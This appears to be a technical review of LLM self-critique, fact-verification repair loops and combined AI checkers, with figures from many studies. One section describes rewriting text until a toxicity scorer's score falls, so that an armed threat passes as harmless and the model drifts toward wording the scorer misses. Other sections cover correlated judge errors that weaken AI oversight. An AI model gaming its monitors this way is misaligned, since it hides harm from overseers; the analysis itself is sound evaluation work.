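Later studies gave the critic more help. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first mistake in a student's solution even when given a correct one. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gave small models the correct answer and asked them to improve their reasoning. Beyond a certain point, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy. If small models can't repair their reasoning when given the answer, they are unlikely to do better without it.

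### Where a second look helps

These failures concern particular models, prompts and tasks, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, so they don't mean that self-correction never works. The case for a second look is strongest when checking an answer is easier than producing it.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on five recent models. In one task, SAT, the model must find values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Finding the values can be hard, but checking them only means going through the list. The other task in the table is a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. "Spoiled" is the share of right first answers that became wrong, calculated from the published results. All figures are percentages.

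| Model | SAT, before and after | SAT, spoiled | Expert questions, before and after | Expert questions, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 6 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 0 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 1 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 1 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 27 |

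(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the expert questions.)

Accuracy rose in every row, but the models' revisions followed very different patterns on the two tasks. On SAT, the models corrected many errors and kept their right answers. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose slightly because it had so many wrong answers to correct. Most of its first answers were probably guesses, and so were its revisions.

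Stav and colleagues report the answers that critique changed from right to wrong as a share of all questions, which makes the damage look smaller. Claude Haiku's figure on the expert questions is 8.5% by that measure. That much damage would matter a great deal to an operator whose model usually gets the first answer right.

The SAT result probably applies to faults that a model can check for by reading the draft, such as a missing section or an incorrect sum. It is weaker evidence about checking factual claims, because checking a fact from memory is the same task as recalling it.

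Training can improve a model's corrections. Google DeepMind's SCoRe, from 2024, used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Models attempted each problem twice and earned a reward when the second attempt corrected a wrong first answer. This kind of training requires problems whose answers software can mark, so it suits maths and programming better than open-ended questions.

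Reasoning models often seem to check themselves as they write out their working. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how eight such models continued thinking after their first answer to a maths problem. In more than 90% of cases, the next answer confirmed the previous one. Usually fewer than 2% of these checks corrected a wrong answer. The extra thinking took 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

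The gain was small but consistently positive, unlike the results of Huang and colleagues. The study also leaves out any checking before the first answer, which may be where much of the useful checking happens. When Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions with more checks, accuracy rose by about 4 points, almost entirely because the first answers improved. A separate critique pass may therefore add less to a reasoning model than to an older one, since the reasoning model has already had time to reconsider.

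An operator can also try to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained small classifiers to pick out these answers, using the first answer and signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when the model revised everything, and 86.0% with the classifier. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier produced no gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory, because the records don't confirm that every classifier was tested on new questions. A team should compare any such filter with revising everything and with revising nothing.

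### Critics that have to find fault

The wording of a critic's prompt affects how often the critic raises false alarms. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same answers to yes-or-no questions. All five lowered accuracy on average, a neutral instruction the least. When forcefully asked to switch answers, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than they corrected.

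A critique pass can also lead a model to replace nearly every draft, even good ones. In a word game that Stav and colleagues used, the model gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick the right words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so the problem was specific to that model and task. Operators can watch for it by tracking how often revision changes the draft.

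More checks also create more chances for a false alarm, as with Shieldstral's ten separate questions about each post. When Tyen and colleagues prompted models about each step separately instead of about the whole solution, the models more often flagged mistakes in solutions that had none.

In *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling manufacturer, go further and require the critic to find fault. GPT-5 writes a draft, identifies exactly three problems (inaccuracies, vague statements or missed requirements), and corrects them. The fixed number is meant to stop the critic from approving a draft without reading it properly.

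Requiring exactly three criticisms also means that a perfect draft gets three. Suppose the help-desk assistant correctly answers that a program may send 100 requests per minute. The critic might ask for a source, then for an example, and then question the number. The next prompt is an instruction to correct every flaw, so the model may replace the right number with a wrong one. If a draft has five real errors, the critic can report only three of them.

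The fixed number also makes the critic useless as a monitor, because every draft gets the same number of flags regardless of its quality. If 80% of drafts are sound, at least 80% of the reported inaccuracies and omissions will be false, however capable the critic is. Flags for vague wording are a partial exception, since almost any text could be more specific.

Freeman and colleagues report that the revised version was better in all 10 trials. Every trial used the same request for a software project plan, and GPT-5 also judged the results. A project plan nearly always has room for more detail, so the harm of forced criticism doesn't show up in this task. The researchers acknowledge that the three flaws may be matters of style and that the number of favorable verdicts can't show whether the flaws were real.

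They also conclude that critique works better than their earlier method, which generated new plans until two in a row were similar. That method won 75 of 100 trials. But the critique method had only ten trials, so the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 69% to 100%, and the two methods could be equally good. A more useful test would give the critic drafts that people had confirmed as correct, allow it to answer "no faults", and count how many drafts the revision spoiled.

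### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was trained to find bugs in code by reading it, without running it. To train it, people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and rated the model's criticisms. Raters preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of comparisons involving ChatGPT's own mistakes. It also caught more bugs than the reviewers did.

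OpenAI's critic model also reported bugs that did not exist. OpenAI could adjust how many bugs the critiques reported by generating many critiques and choosing among them with a score that gave more or less credit for each additional problem. More credit produced longer critiques, with more real bugs and more invented ones. The setting works like a detector's threshold, and the right choice depends on how the critique is used. A programmer can dismiss an invented bug after a minute's work, whereas an automatic loop may rewrite working code to fix it.

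People who wrote critiques with CriticGPT's help found about as many bugs as the model did alone and invented fewer. This supports using a critic to help a reviewer, but it is weaker evidence about an unsupervised loop, where nobody removes the false alarms before the rewrite.

### Microsoft's Critique

In March 2026, Microsoft added a feature called Critique to its Researcher agent, which writes reports from web pages and a company's documents. According to Microsoft, an OpenAI GPT model writes the report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. A model from another company may detect errors that the first model repeats.

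The reviewer assesses how reliable the sources are, looks for gaps in the report and checks that each key claim has a citation, then produces an improved report. Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), attributes the better citations mainly to better use of existing sources, so the feature is closer to a critique pass than to a new round of research.

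Microsoft tested the system with Critique on 100 research tasks from *DRACO* (2026), a paper from the search company Perplexity. The tasks draw on requests to Perplexity's research tool. The system scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the paper, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft also reports this as a 13.88% improvement, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

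However, this comparison can't isolate the effect of adding a second model as reviewer. Microsoft's and Perplexity's products also have different drafting models, search systems and prompts, and may use different amounts of computation on each report. Microsoft took Perplexity's score from the paper instead of running both systems side by side. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* still presents the result as evidence that several models significantly outperform one.

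Microsoft's comparison with its own single-model Researcher is more informative. Critique added 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. This suggests that the added stage helps, but there are still several possible reasons. The system may gain from any second pass, from extra computation, or from Claude being better than GPT at writing the final report. Four more versions would help to separate them:

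- GPT writes several drafts and picks the best, using as much computation as Critique.
- GPT reviews and rewrites its own draft under the same instructions.
- Claude writes the report alone.
- Claude reviews and rewrites its own draft.

Microsoft's announcement reports no test with the same model as both writer and reviewer. If GPT reviewing its own drafts scored as well as the mixed system, the second company's model would be unnecessary. If Claude alone did as well, the gain would come from the choice of writer.

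The factual gain also doesn't measure harm to individual claims. The judge, GPT-5.2, scored whole reports against a list of criteria, so a report's score could rise if it gained several correct statements and lost one that had been right. To calculate the recovery and harm rates, Microsoft would have to compare the claims in each draft with those in the final report.

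## Verification passes that use outside evidence or tools

A verification pass can check the help-desk assistant's answer of 1,000 requests per minute against the documentation. If the documentation contradicts the answer, a model can then correct it.

This turns a detector into a repair loop:

1. The system splits the draft into claims, looks for evidence on each one, and has a verifier mark it as supported, refuted or undetermined.
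2. A model rewrites the refuted claims and tries to leave the rest alone.
3. The system checks the new answer in the same way. It stops when the verifier refutes nothing, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The final check is meant to catch any new errors the rewrite introduces. But it uses the same verifier as the first check, so it will probably miss errors that the first check missed.

### RARR and CRITIC

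In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built an early system that checks a passage against web evidence and corrects it. A language model writes search questions about the passage, and the system keeps the most relevant web snippet for each question. The model then decides whether the snippet and the passage give the same answer to the question, and edits the passage only if they disagree.

Gao and colleagues measured how many sentences the sources supported and how often the edited passage kept the original's full intent. The table shows results for answers to factual questions.

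| Editor | Sentences with support, before and after | Intent fully preserved |
|---|---|---|
| EFEC, an earlier editor | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% |
| RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% |

EFEC gained more support, but often by cutting a passage down to one sentence. An editor could even reach 100% support by replacing the answer with a copy of a web page. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends that tests of revision report both the newly supported claims and how much of the supported original text was kept.

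RARR also made some passages worse. One correctly listed NBC as the network that aired the series *In the Heat of the Night* from 1988 to 1992. The search returned a page from MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV. In another passage, Homer Simpson had five fingers and could therefore count to five on one hand. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged. A loop that compares each claim only with outside evidence can miss this kind of contradiction within an answer.

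*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to other tools. ChatGPT checked its answers to questions with Google and its solutions to maths problems by running them as Python programs. Checking with search raised its F1 by an average of 7.7 points across three sets of questions, compared with 2.3 points when the model had to generate the evidence from memory.

On 1,319 school maths problems, ChatGPT got 363 wrong at first. The loop corrected 117 of these (a recovery rate of 32%) but made 41 of the 956 right answers wrong (a harm rate of 4.3%). Those 41 were 14% of the 287 answers that were wrong at the end. Running a program shows whether it crashes and what number it produces, but not whether it represents the problem correctly.

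### Rewriting text until its toxicity score falls

Gou and colleagues also used Perspective to make text less toxic. They took 1,000 harmless sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and had models continue each one 25 times. They scored every continuation with Perspective and put the worst score into the next prompt, such as 39% toxicity for insult. The model then wrote a different continuation. They repeated this until the overall score fell below 10%, or for at most four rounds.

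For ChatGPT, the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring above 50% fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When the model estimated the scores itself, the share was 22.3%, slightly worse than with no loop.

But Perspective both guided the rewriting and measured the result. A loop that rewrites text until its score is low will produce low scores whether or not the text is harmless. In one published success, a man in the original text orders someone to kneel or be shot. In the rewritten version, a man aims his pistol at an officer and makes a demand. The score fell from 0.427 to 0.015, although the text still describes an armed threat.

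Suppose a model writes 1,000 toxic drafts, and the same scorer is used to filter them and to monitor the final outputs. The scorer misses 20% of toxic text, so it passes 200 drafts and sends back 800 for rewriting. Each rewrite has a 70% chance of being harmless, and the loop continues until the scorer passes everything. About 63 of the 800 will end up toxic but unflagged. The number of toxic outputs has fallen from 1,000 to 263, but the scorer's count has fallen from 800 to zero.

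The true result could be worse, because the example assumes that the scorer misses problems in rewritten text no more often than in first drafts. A model that receives the score after each attempt may move towards wording that the scorer doesn't recognise. Cai and colleagues list this among the general risks of automatic checkers, which a system can exploit or overfit. An operator who uses a scorer in a rewriting loop should therefore measure the finished text with a different one, and have people label a sample that includes unflagged outputs.

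The same problem affects loops that check facts. They stop when the verifier flags no more errors, so its own verdicts can't show how many errors are left.

### How a right answer becomes a wrong one

In one of the failures that Gou and colleagues published, a loop spoils a correct claim. The task was to name the city of the conference that the Tennessee Volunteers football team belongs to.

1. The draft answers that the team plays in the Southeastern Conference, which has its headquarters in Birmingham, Alabama. This is correct.
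2. The first search returns a page that places the University of Tennessee in Knoxville.
3. The second search confirms that the conference has its headquarters in Birmingham.
4. The model nevertheless marks the answer as incorrect. It decides that the question is about where the team plays.
5. The rewrite keeps the sentence about Birmingham, adds that the team plays in Knoxville, and gives Knoxville as the answer.

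The search found evidence that supported the draft, but the verdict was wrong and the rewriting step followed it. A rewriter that receives only a list of refuted claims cannot respond well to a false refutation, because any change that follows the verdict makes the answer less accurate.

### The cardiology study

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 160 questions about four recent guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. Of these questions, 100 describe a patient, based on published case reports, and 60 ask for specific facts. The evidence came from 627 guideline records, whose tables and figures they had checked by hand against the originals.

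The system has five stages:

1. GPT-5.4 writes an answer of six or seven sentences from memory. The prompt tells it to be specific and not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini splits the answer into claims and separates guideline facts from statements about the patient.
3. The software retrieves the five guideline passages closest to each guideline claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini marks the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable and gives a one-line reason.
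5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims. The system then splits and checks the new answer, and repeats the correction up to three times.

The researchers compared four retrieval set-ups. One kept each guideline table in large pieces, and another split recommendation tables into single recommendations. The other two also used the small pieces, but one searched only the relevant guideline and the other searched only the relevant sections of it. The researchers ran every question three times under each set-up, for a total of 1,920 final answers.

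In the first round of checking, the verifier refuted 606 claims. The researchers audited all of them by hand, and an internist confirmed those they classed as hallucinations.

| Audit result | Claims refuted |
|---|---|
| Contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| Agrees with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 |
| Correct according to another source, no contradiction in the guideline | 50 |
| Follows a different version of the guideline | 37 |

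The next table shows results for each retrieval set-up. Precision is the share of refuted claims that actually contradict the guideline. The last column counts distinct hallucinations, since the same one could appear in several runs.

| Retrieval set-up | Refuted | Precision | Distinct hallucinations caught, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pieces | 141 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Small pieces | 154 | 46.8% | 42 |
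| Small pieces, right guideline | 157 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Small pieces, right sections | 154 | 50.6% | 47 |

Limiting the search to the right sections helped most. The researchers knew which sections each question came from, but a live service would have to ask the user or guess.

An operator who treated every refutation as a hallucination would report about twice as many hallucinations as the audit found. But precision depends partly on what counts as an error. A doctor would probably consider advice from an outdated guideline wrong, and counting the 37 claims of this kind as errors raises overall precision from 47% to 53%.

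The precision could also be higher because some of the 235 "verifier errors" may be real hallucinations. GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge with the same passages, also refuted 113 of them. The internist's confirmation covered only the claims the researchers had classed as hallucinations.

This second judge reviewed the 606 refutations and 300 claims that the verifier had marked as supported. The two models agreed on 74.2% of these 906 decisions, with a kappa of 0.505. The judge did not confirm 223 of the refutations but disputed only 11 of the supported claims. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have accepted some of its own mistakes.

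Two thirds of the 59 distinct hallucinations were small changes to a number or to the strength of a recommendation, such as "is recommended" in place of "should be considered". Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain. A verifier therefore has to notice small differences between similar sentences, which is harder than spotting an invented study.

The whole project cost $51.82 in model fees, including building the dataset and the second judge's review. The main runs cost about 1.7 cents per answer that the system checked and corrected. At that price, checking 100,000 answers would cost about $1,650. These figures exclude the hours people spent on the audit.

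### Testing the 1.7% figure

Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained genuine errors, which they describe as a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude from the 284 hallucinations at the start. However, this compares a number of answers with a number of claims. The 32 answers contained 49 wrong claims, so the number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold.

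The 284 and the 49 also include only claims that the verifier refuted, so they miss any errors it accepted. To estimate how many it accepted, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims that the second judge had disputed. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimated the error rate among accepted claims at 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

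They apply this rate to 14,274 accepted claims, which gives about 452 errors. The table combines that estimate with the 284 hallucinations caught. The last two rows depend on the assumption that rewriting did not change the claims the verifier had accepted.

| | Few missed errors | Best estimate | Many missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims accepted | 95 | 452 | 963 |
| Wrong claims caught | 284 | 284 | 284 |
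| Catch rate | 75% | 39% | 23% |
| Wrong claims in final answers | 144 | 501 | 1,012 |
| Reduction in wrong claims | 62% | 32% | 19% |

The best estimate is that the verifier caught about 39% of the errors and the loop removed about a third of them, far short of a tenfold reduction. About one undetected error would remain for every four final answers.

The units appear to match, since the 606 refuted and 14,274 accepted claims add up to 14,880. This is exactly four times 3,720, as expected if each claim in the first drafts went through all four set-ups. But the blind sample included only claims marked as supported, while the accepted total seems to include unverifiable ones too. If the unverifiable claims are wrong more often, the catch rate is below 39%.

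The estimate also depends on one internist, who is one of the paper's three authors, and on five errors. Two of the five were the same mistake in different answers, which gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. The range from 23% to 75% covers only sampling uncertainty.

The low base rate also explains the low precision. Only about 5% of the claims were wrong at the start, so although the verifier refuted only about 2% of the correct claims, these false refutations outnumbered the valid ones.

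### What three runs can catch

Masimov and colleagues report that a single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 distinct hallucinations, depending on the set-up, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. They recommend running the system three times where missed errors matter. These percentages are based only on hallucinations that at least one run flagged, so they leave out any error that every run missed.

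The result also depends on whether GPT-5.4 wrote new answers for each run. In the paper's description of the pipeline, the model writes one answer per question, but in the description of the experiment, it writes a new answer to each question in every run, and the four retrieval set-ups share that answer. If the second description is right, a hallucination could be missing from a run because the model never wrote it in that run.

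Suppose the model gives a wrong threshold in its first answer and the right one in its second and third. A perfect verifier flags the error in the first run and nothing in the others. By the paper's measure, the verifier's average recall is 33% for a single run and its recall over three runs is 100%, even though it missed no errors and the extra runs did not improve the first answer.

An operator therefore cannot expect a catch rate of 71% to 80% for one delivered answer. To measure the benefit of repetition, the researchers would have to run the verifier three times on the same answer. Repetition would help with errors that the verifier catches only sometimes, but as Cai and colleagues point out, further sampling does not change a systematic error.

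### Harm done by correction

The audit also tracked what happened to each distinct claim after the verifier refuted it. The table compares the 59 hallucinations with 75 correct claims that the verifier refuted by mistake.

| Result of correction | Hallucinations | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Wrong because of the rewrite | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
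| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

The loop repaired 38 hallucinations but turned 15 correct claims into errors, or about two new errors for every five repairs. An operator who counted only the repairs would miss the errors the loop introduced.

Weakening a claim is a milder kind of damage. A rewriter can pass verification by replacing a firm recommendation with a vague one, such as advice that a treatment may suit some patients. The new claim may be true, but it is less useful to a doctor deciding whether to give the treatment. Rewriting weakened 17 of the 75 correct claims and 11 of 18 claims that were correct according to another source.

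Under the four set-ups, 85.2% to 95.1% of correction loops ended with the verifier refuting nothing. The claim may have become correct, vague, or wrong in a way the verifier didn't detect. Rewording alone can also affect a verifier. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) had language models rewrite claims before other models checked them. The effect was small. One Gemma model's F1 fell from 0.824 to between 0.798 and 0.814.

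In the cardiology paper, correction introduced 17 of the 49 wrong claims that the verifier still refuted at the end, which the paper reports as 35% of the genuine errors in final answers. If the final answers also contained about 452 errors that the verifier had accepted from the start, those 17 would be about 3% of the total. The paper separately counts 44 cases of harm from correction, so up to 27 more may have reached the final answers with the verifier's approval. Even all 44 would be under 10% of the estimated errors. Most errors in the final answers were probably ones that the verifier never refuted.

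A better verifier would catch more of these errors and do less harm. The second judge did not refute 45.5% of the 44 claims that correction made wrong, so the loop would have left those claims unchanged if that judge had made the decision. Masimov and colleagues also suggest a program that compares the numbers and recommendation verbs in a claim with those in the guideline, and they estimate that it would have caught four of the five errors in the blind review. *CardioAgent* (2026) describes a system that works with the same society's guidelines and includes a numerical consistency checker.

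### Cancer guidelines and tumour-board cases

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) tested a similar loop on cancer treatment in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. GPT-4o wrote each draft with guideline passages in its prompt, whereas the cardiology system wrote from memory. The loop then retrieved seven new passages for each claim, marked the claim true or false, and rewrote claims marked false up to three times. Medical raters checked the verdicts on both accepted and rejected claims, so the study directly measures the share of false claims that the loop caught.

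| | Prostate cancer, for tuning | Prostate and breast cancer, test | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Catch rate | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Precision | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The researchers measured the 78% on the same questions they used to choose their prompts. On the other three sets, the loop caught about half of the errors, not far from the 39% estimated for the cardiology system. Precision was much higher than in the cardiology study, but the 100% is based on very few flags. The loop changed only about seven of the 60 test answers.

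The tumour-board questions came from real patients whose cases had gone to a hospital's panel of specialists. Here the loop improved 20 of the 40 answers and made three worse. The guidelines have no ready-made answers for such cases, so the drafts had more room for improvement. However, one supervised rater assessed this set, while four blinded physicians rated the test set.

The loop also turned 17% of the correct tumour-board claims it had wrongly flagged into false ones. This was probably one claim of six, since the published percentages fit 34 correct flags and six false ones. The similar rate in the cardiology study came from 15 of 75.

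Results also depended on the model. Vladika and colleagues ran the loop with several open models on the 50 tuning questions. With MedGemma 27B, it improved 30% of answers and made 6% worse. With Qwen 3 32B, it improved 18% and made 16% worse, and with OpenBioLLM 70B, it improved only 4% and made 10% worse. An operator who changes the model inside a loop should therefore measure both rates again.

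Checking against evidence didn't always beat a plain critique. On AMEGA, a set of 20 patient cases with criteria for good answers, the loop raised GPT-4o's score by 1.1 points and Self-Refine raised it by 2.9. For the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the loop raised the score by 4.4 points and Self-Refine by 0.8. The criteria probably favour answers that cover more of the guideline. Self-Refine can add missing advice, while the loop only rewrites claims it judges false. GPT-4o also scored the answers and may have favoured its own revisions.

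The checking and rewriting used about ten times as many tokens as the first draft, but they let the system link each claim to a guideline passage, so a doctor can check the source. In a test of this linking, GPT-4o's first choice was the right passage for 75% of claims.

### Other results checked by people

*Multi-Modal Fact-Verification Framework for Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger reduction in errors. Human evaluation found 67% fewer factual errors after correction, with 94% of the original quality preserved. The system replaces simple factual errors, adds a hedge to uncertain claims and names a source for disputed ones, then checks the new answer. A net reduction of 67% could come from correcting 67 of 100 errors and adding none, or from correcting 80 and adding 13, which would do more harm to users whose first answer was right.

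Rewriting seems to work well when the error is real. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-R1 found 83% to 94% of the errors in three sets of reports, and 95% of its corrections were valid. In the tumour-board cases, the loop improved 97% of the claims it had correctly flagged. The 95% and 97% figures leave out correct statements that the model wrongly tried to fix.

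Tests with planted errors can have the same gap. *Conversational Multi-Agentic Network-Driven Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction With ChatDRex* reports a test of ChatDRex, an assistant for drug research, on ten cases that each contained an unsupported conclusion, such as a drug acting on the wrong protein. The system corrected all of them in most runs. But every case needed a correction, so the test could not show how often the system would rewrite a conclusion that was already right.

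## Combining and placing several checks

An operator who finds one check too weak can add another. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the second check catches errors the first misses.

### Two checks and two rules

Two checks might each catch 70% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of acceptable answers. The system can flag an answer when either check does, or only when both do.

If the checks make their mistakes independently, the probabilities multiply. Both checks miss an error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the "either" rule catches 91% of errors. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The "both" rule catches 0.7² = 49% of errors, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05² = 0.25%.

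Checks rarely fail independently, because an error that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for this case. With *m*₁ and *m*₂ as the two miss rates and ρ as the correlation between the misses:

both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two checks each miss 30% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 17.4% of errors get past both checks, nearly twice the 9% expected if the misses were independent. The same formula works for false alarms.

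| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if 5% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 70% | 5% | 42% |
| Either, independent | 91% | 9.75% | 33% |
| Either, correlation 0.4 | 82.6% | 7.85% | 36% |
| Both, independent | 49% | 0.25% | 91% |
| Both, correlation 0.4 | 57.4% | 2.15% | 58% |

Correlation between the checks' errors weakens the "both" rule the most. A team that multiplied the two false-alarm rates would expect about one flag in eleven to be wrong, but two in five would be.

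With the counts Do Rosario and Atef published for the decision model Jev and for GPT-6 Astra, we can work out how both rules perform on real claims, 198 of them unsupported and 297 supported.

| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 76.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 85.9% | 26.6% |
| Either | 87.9% | 30.6% |
| Both | 74.7% | 14.1% |

Adding Jev to Astra under the "either" rule catches four more unsupported claims but wrongly flags twelve more supported ones. Both models missed the same 24 unsupported claims, but they would share only six or seven misses if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.6, well above the 0.4 in the example.

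### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

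This measures whether two models give the same wrong answer, not how often both are wrong. It matters when one model judges another, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to mark it correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company as the judge.

Excluding models from the judge's own family does not remove the judge's bias. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine judges and found that each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

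Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and its best single member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, though, because Kohli counted any answer that differed from the majority of 100 annotators as an error and deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

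Law exams have clearer answers, but voting among models did worse on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Pairwise correlations can also underestimate how often all the models in a large panel fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and every model failed on the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted from pairwise correlations. Likewise, no voting rule can flag an error that every check in a panel passes.

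### Choosing a checker from another developer

Teams often pick a checker from a different company, hoping it will have different weaknesses. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used models from several families and concluded, with more confidence than the evidence supports, that its audit shared no blind spot with the system it audited.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open models on the same true and false claims, using probes to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models still accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The rate at which both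 models accepted a false claim ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models were related.

This follows from the formula. If two checks each miss 30% of errors, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of errors that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one check with a model that misses 20% reduces that share to 12.6%.

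In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) had several models look for 346 planted errors in financial text. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. Both missed the same 45, about twice the 23 expected if the models missed errors independently. Together the two models caught 301 errors, as many as Qwen3.5-397B caught alone.

If two checkers are equally accurate, it therefore makes sense to choose the one from a different developer. Microsoft's pairing of GPT with Claude may benefit from this difference. But a more accurate checker from the same company can be the better choice. An operator can compare the candidates by running both on a few hundred of its own confirmed errors and counting how many each catches that the existing check misses.

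### Cascades

Running two checks on everything takes a lot of compute. In a cascade, a lightweight check screens all the traffic and forwards only some of it to a check that needs more compute. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a cascade for video in which a light model filters out low-risk uploads and a large one examines the rest.

With two stages, the cheap stage saves money if the share of items it settles is larger than the ratio of its cost to the cost of the next stage, according to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026). A check that costs half as much as the next one has to settle more than half of the items. Jev costs about 0.5% as much as GPT-6 Astra, so running it first saves money if it settles more than about 0.5% of the items.

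The catch rate has a ceiling. Let *c*₁ be the share of errors that the cheap check passes on and *c*₂ the share of those that the expensive check catches:

cascade catch rate = *c*₁ × *c*₂ ≤ *c*₁

If the lightweight first check forwards 80% of errors to the next model, the cascade misses at least 20% of errors, even if that model is perfect. HaluGate is limited in the same way. The first check should therefore have a low threshold for forwarding outputs.

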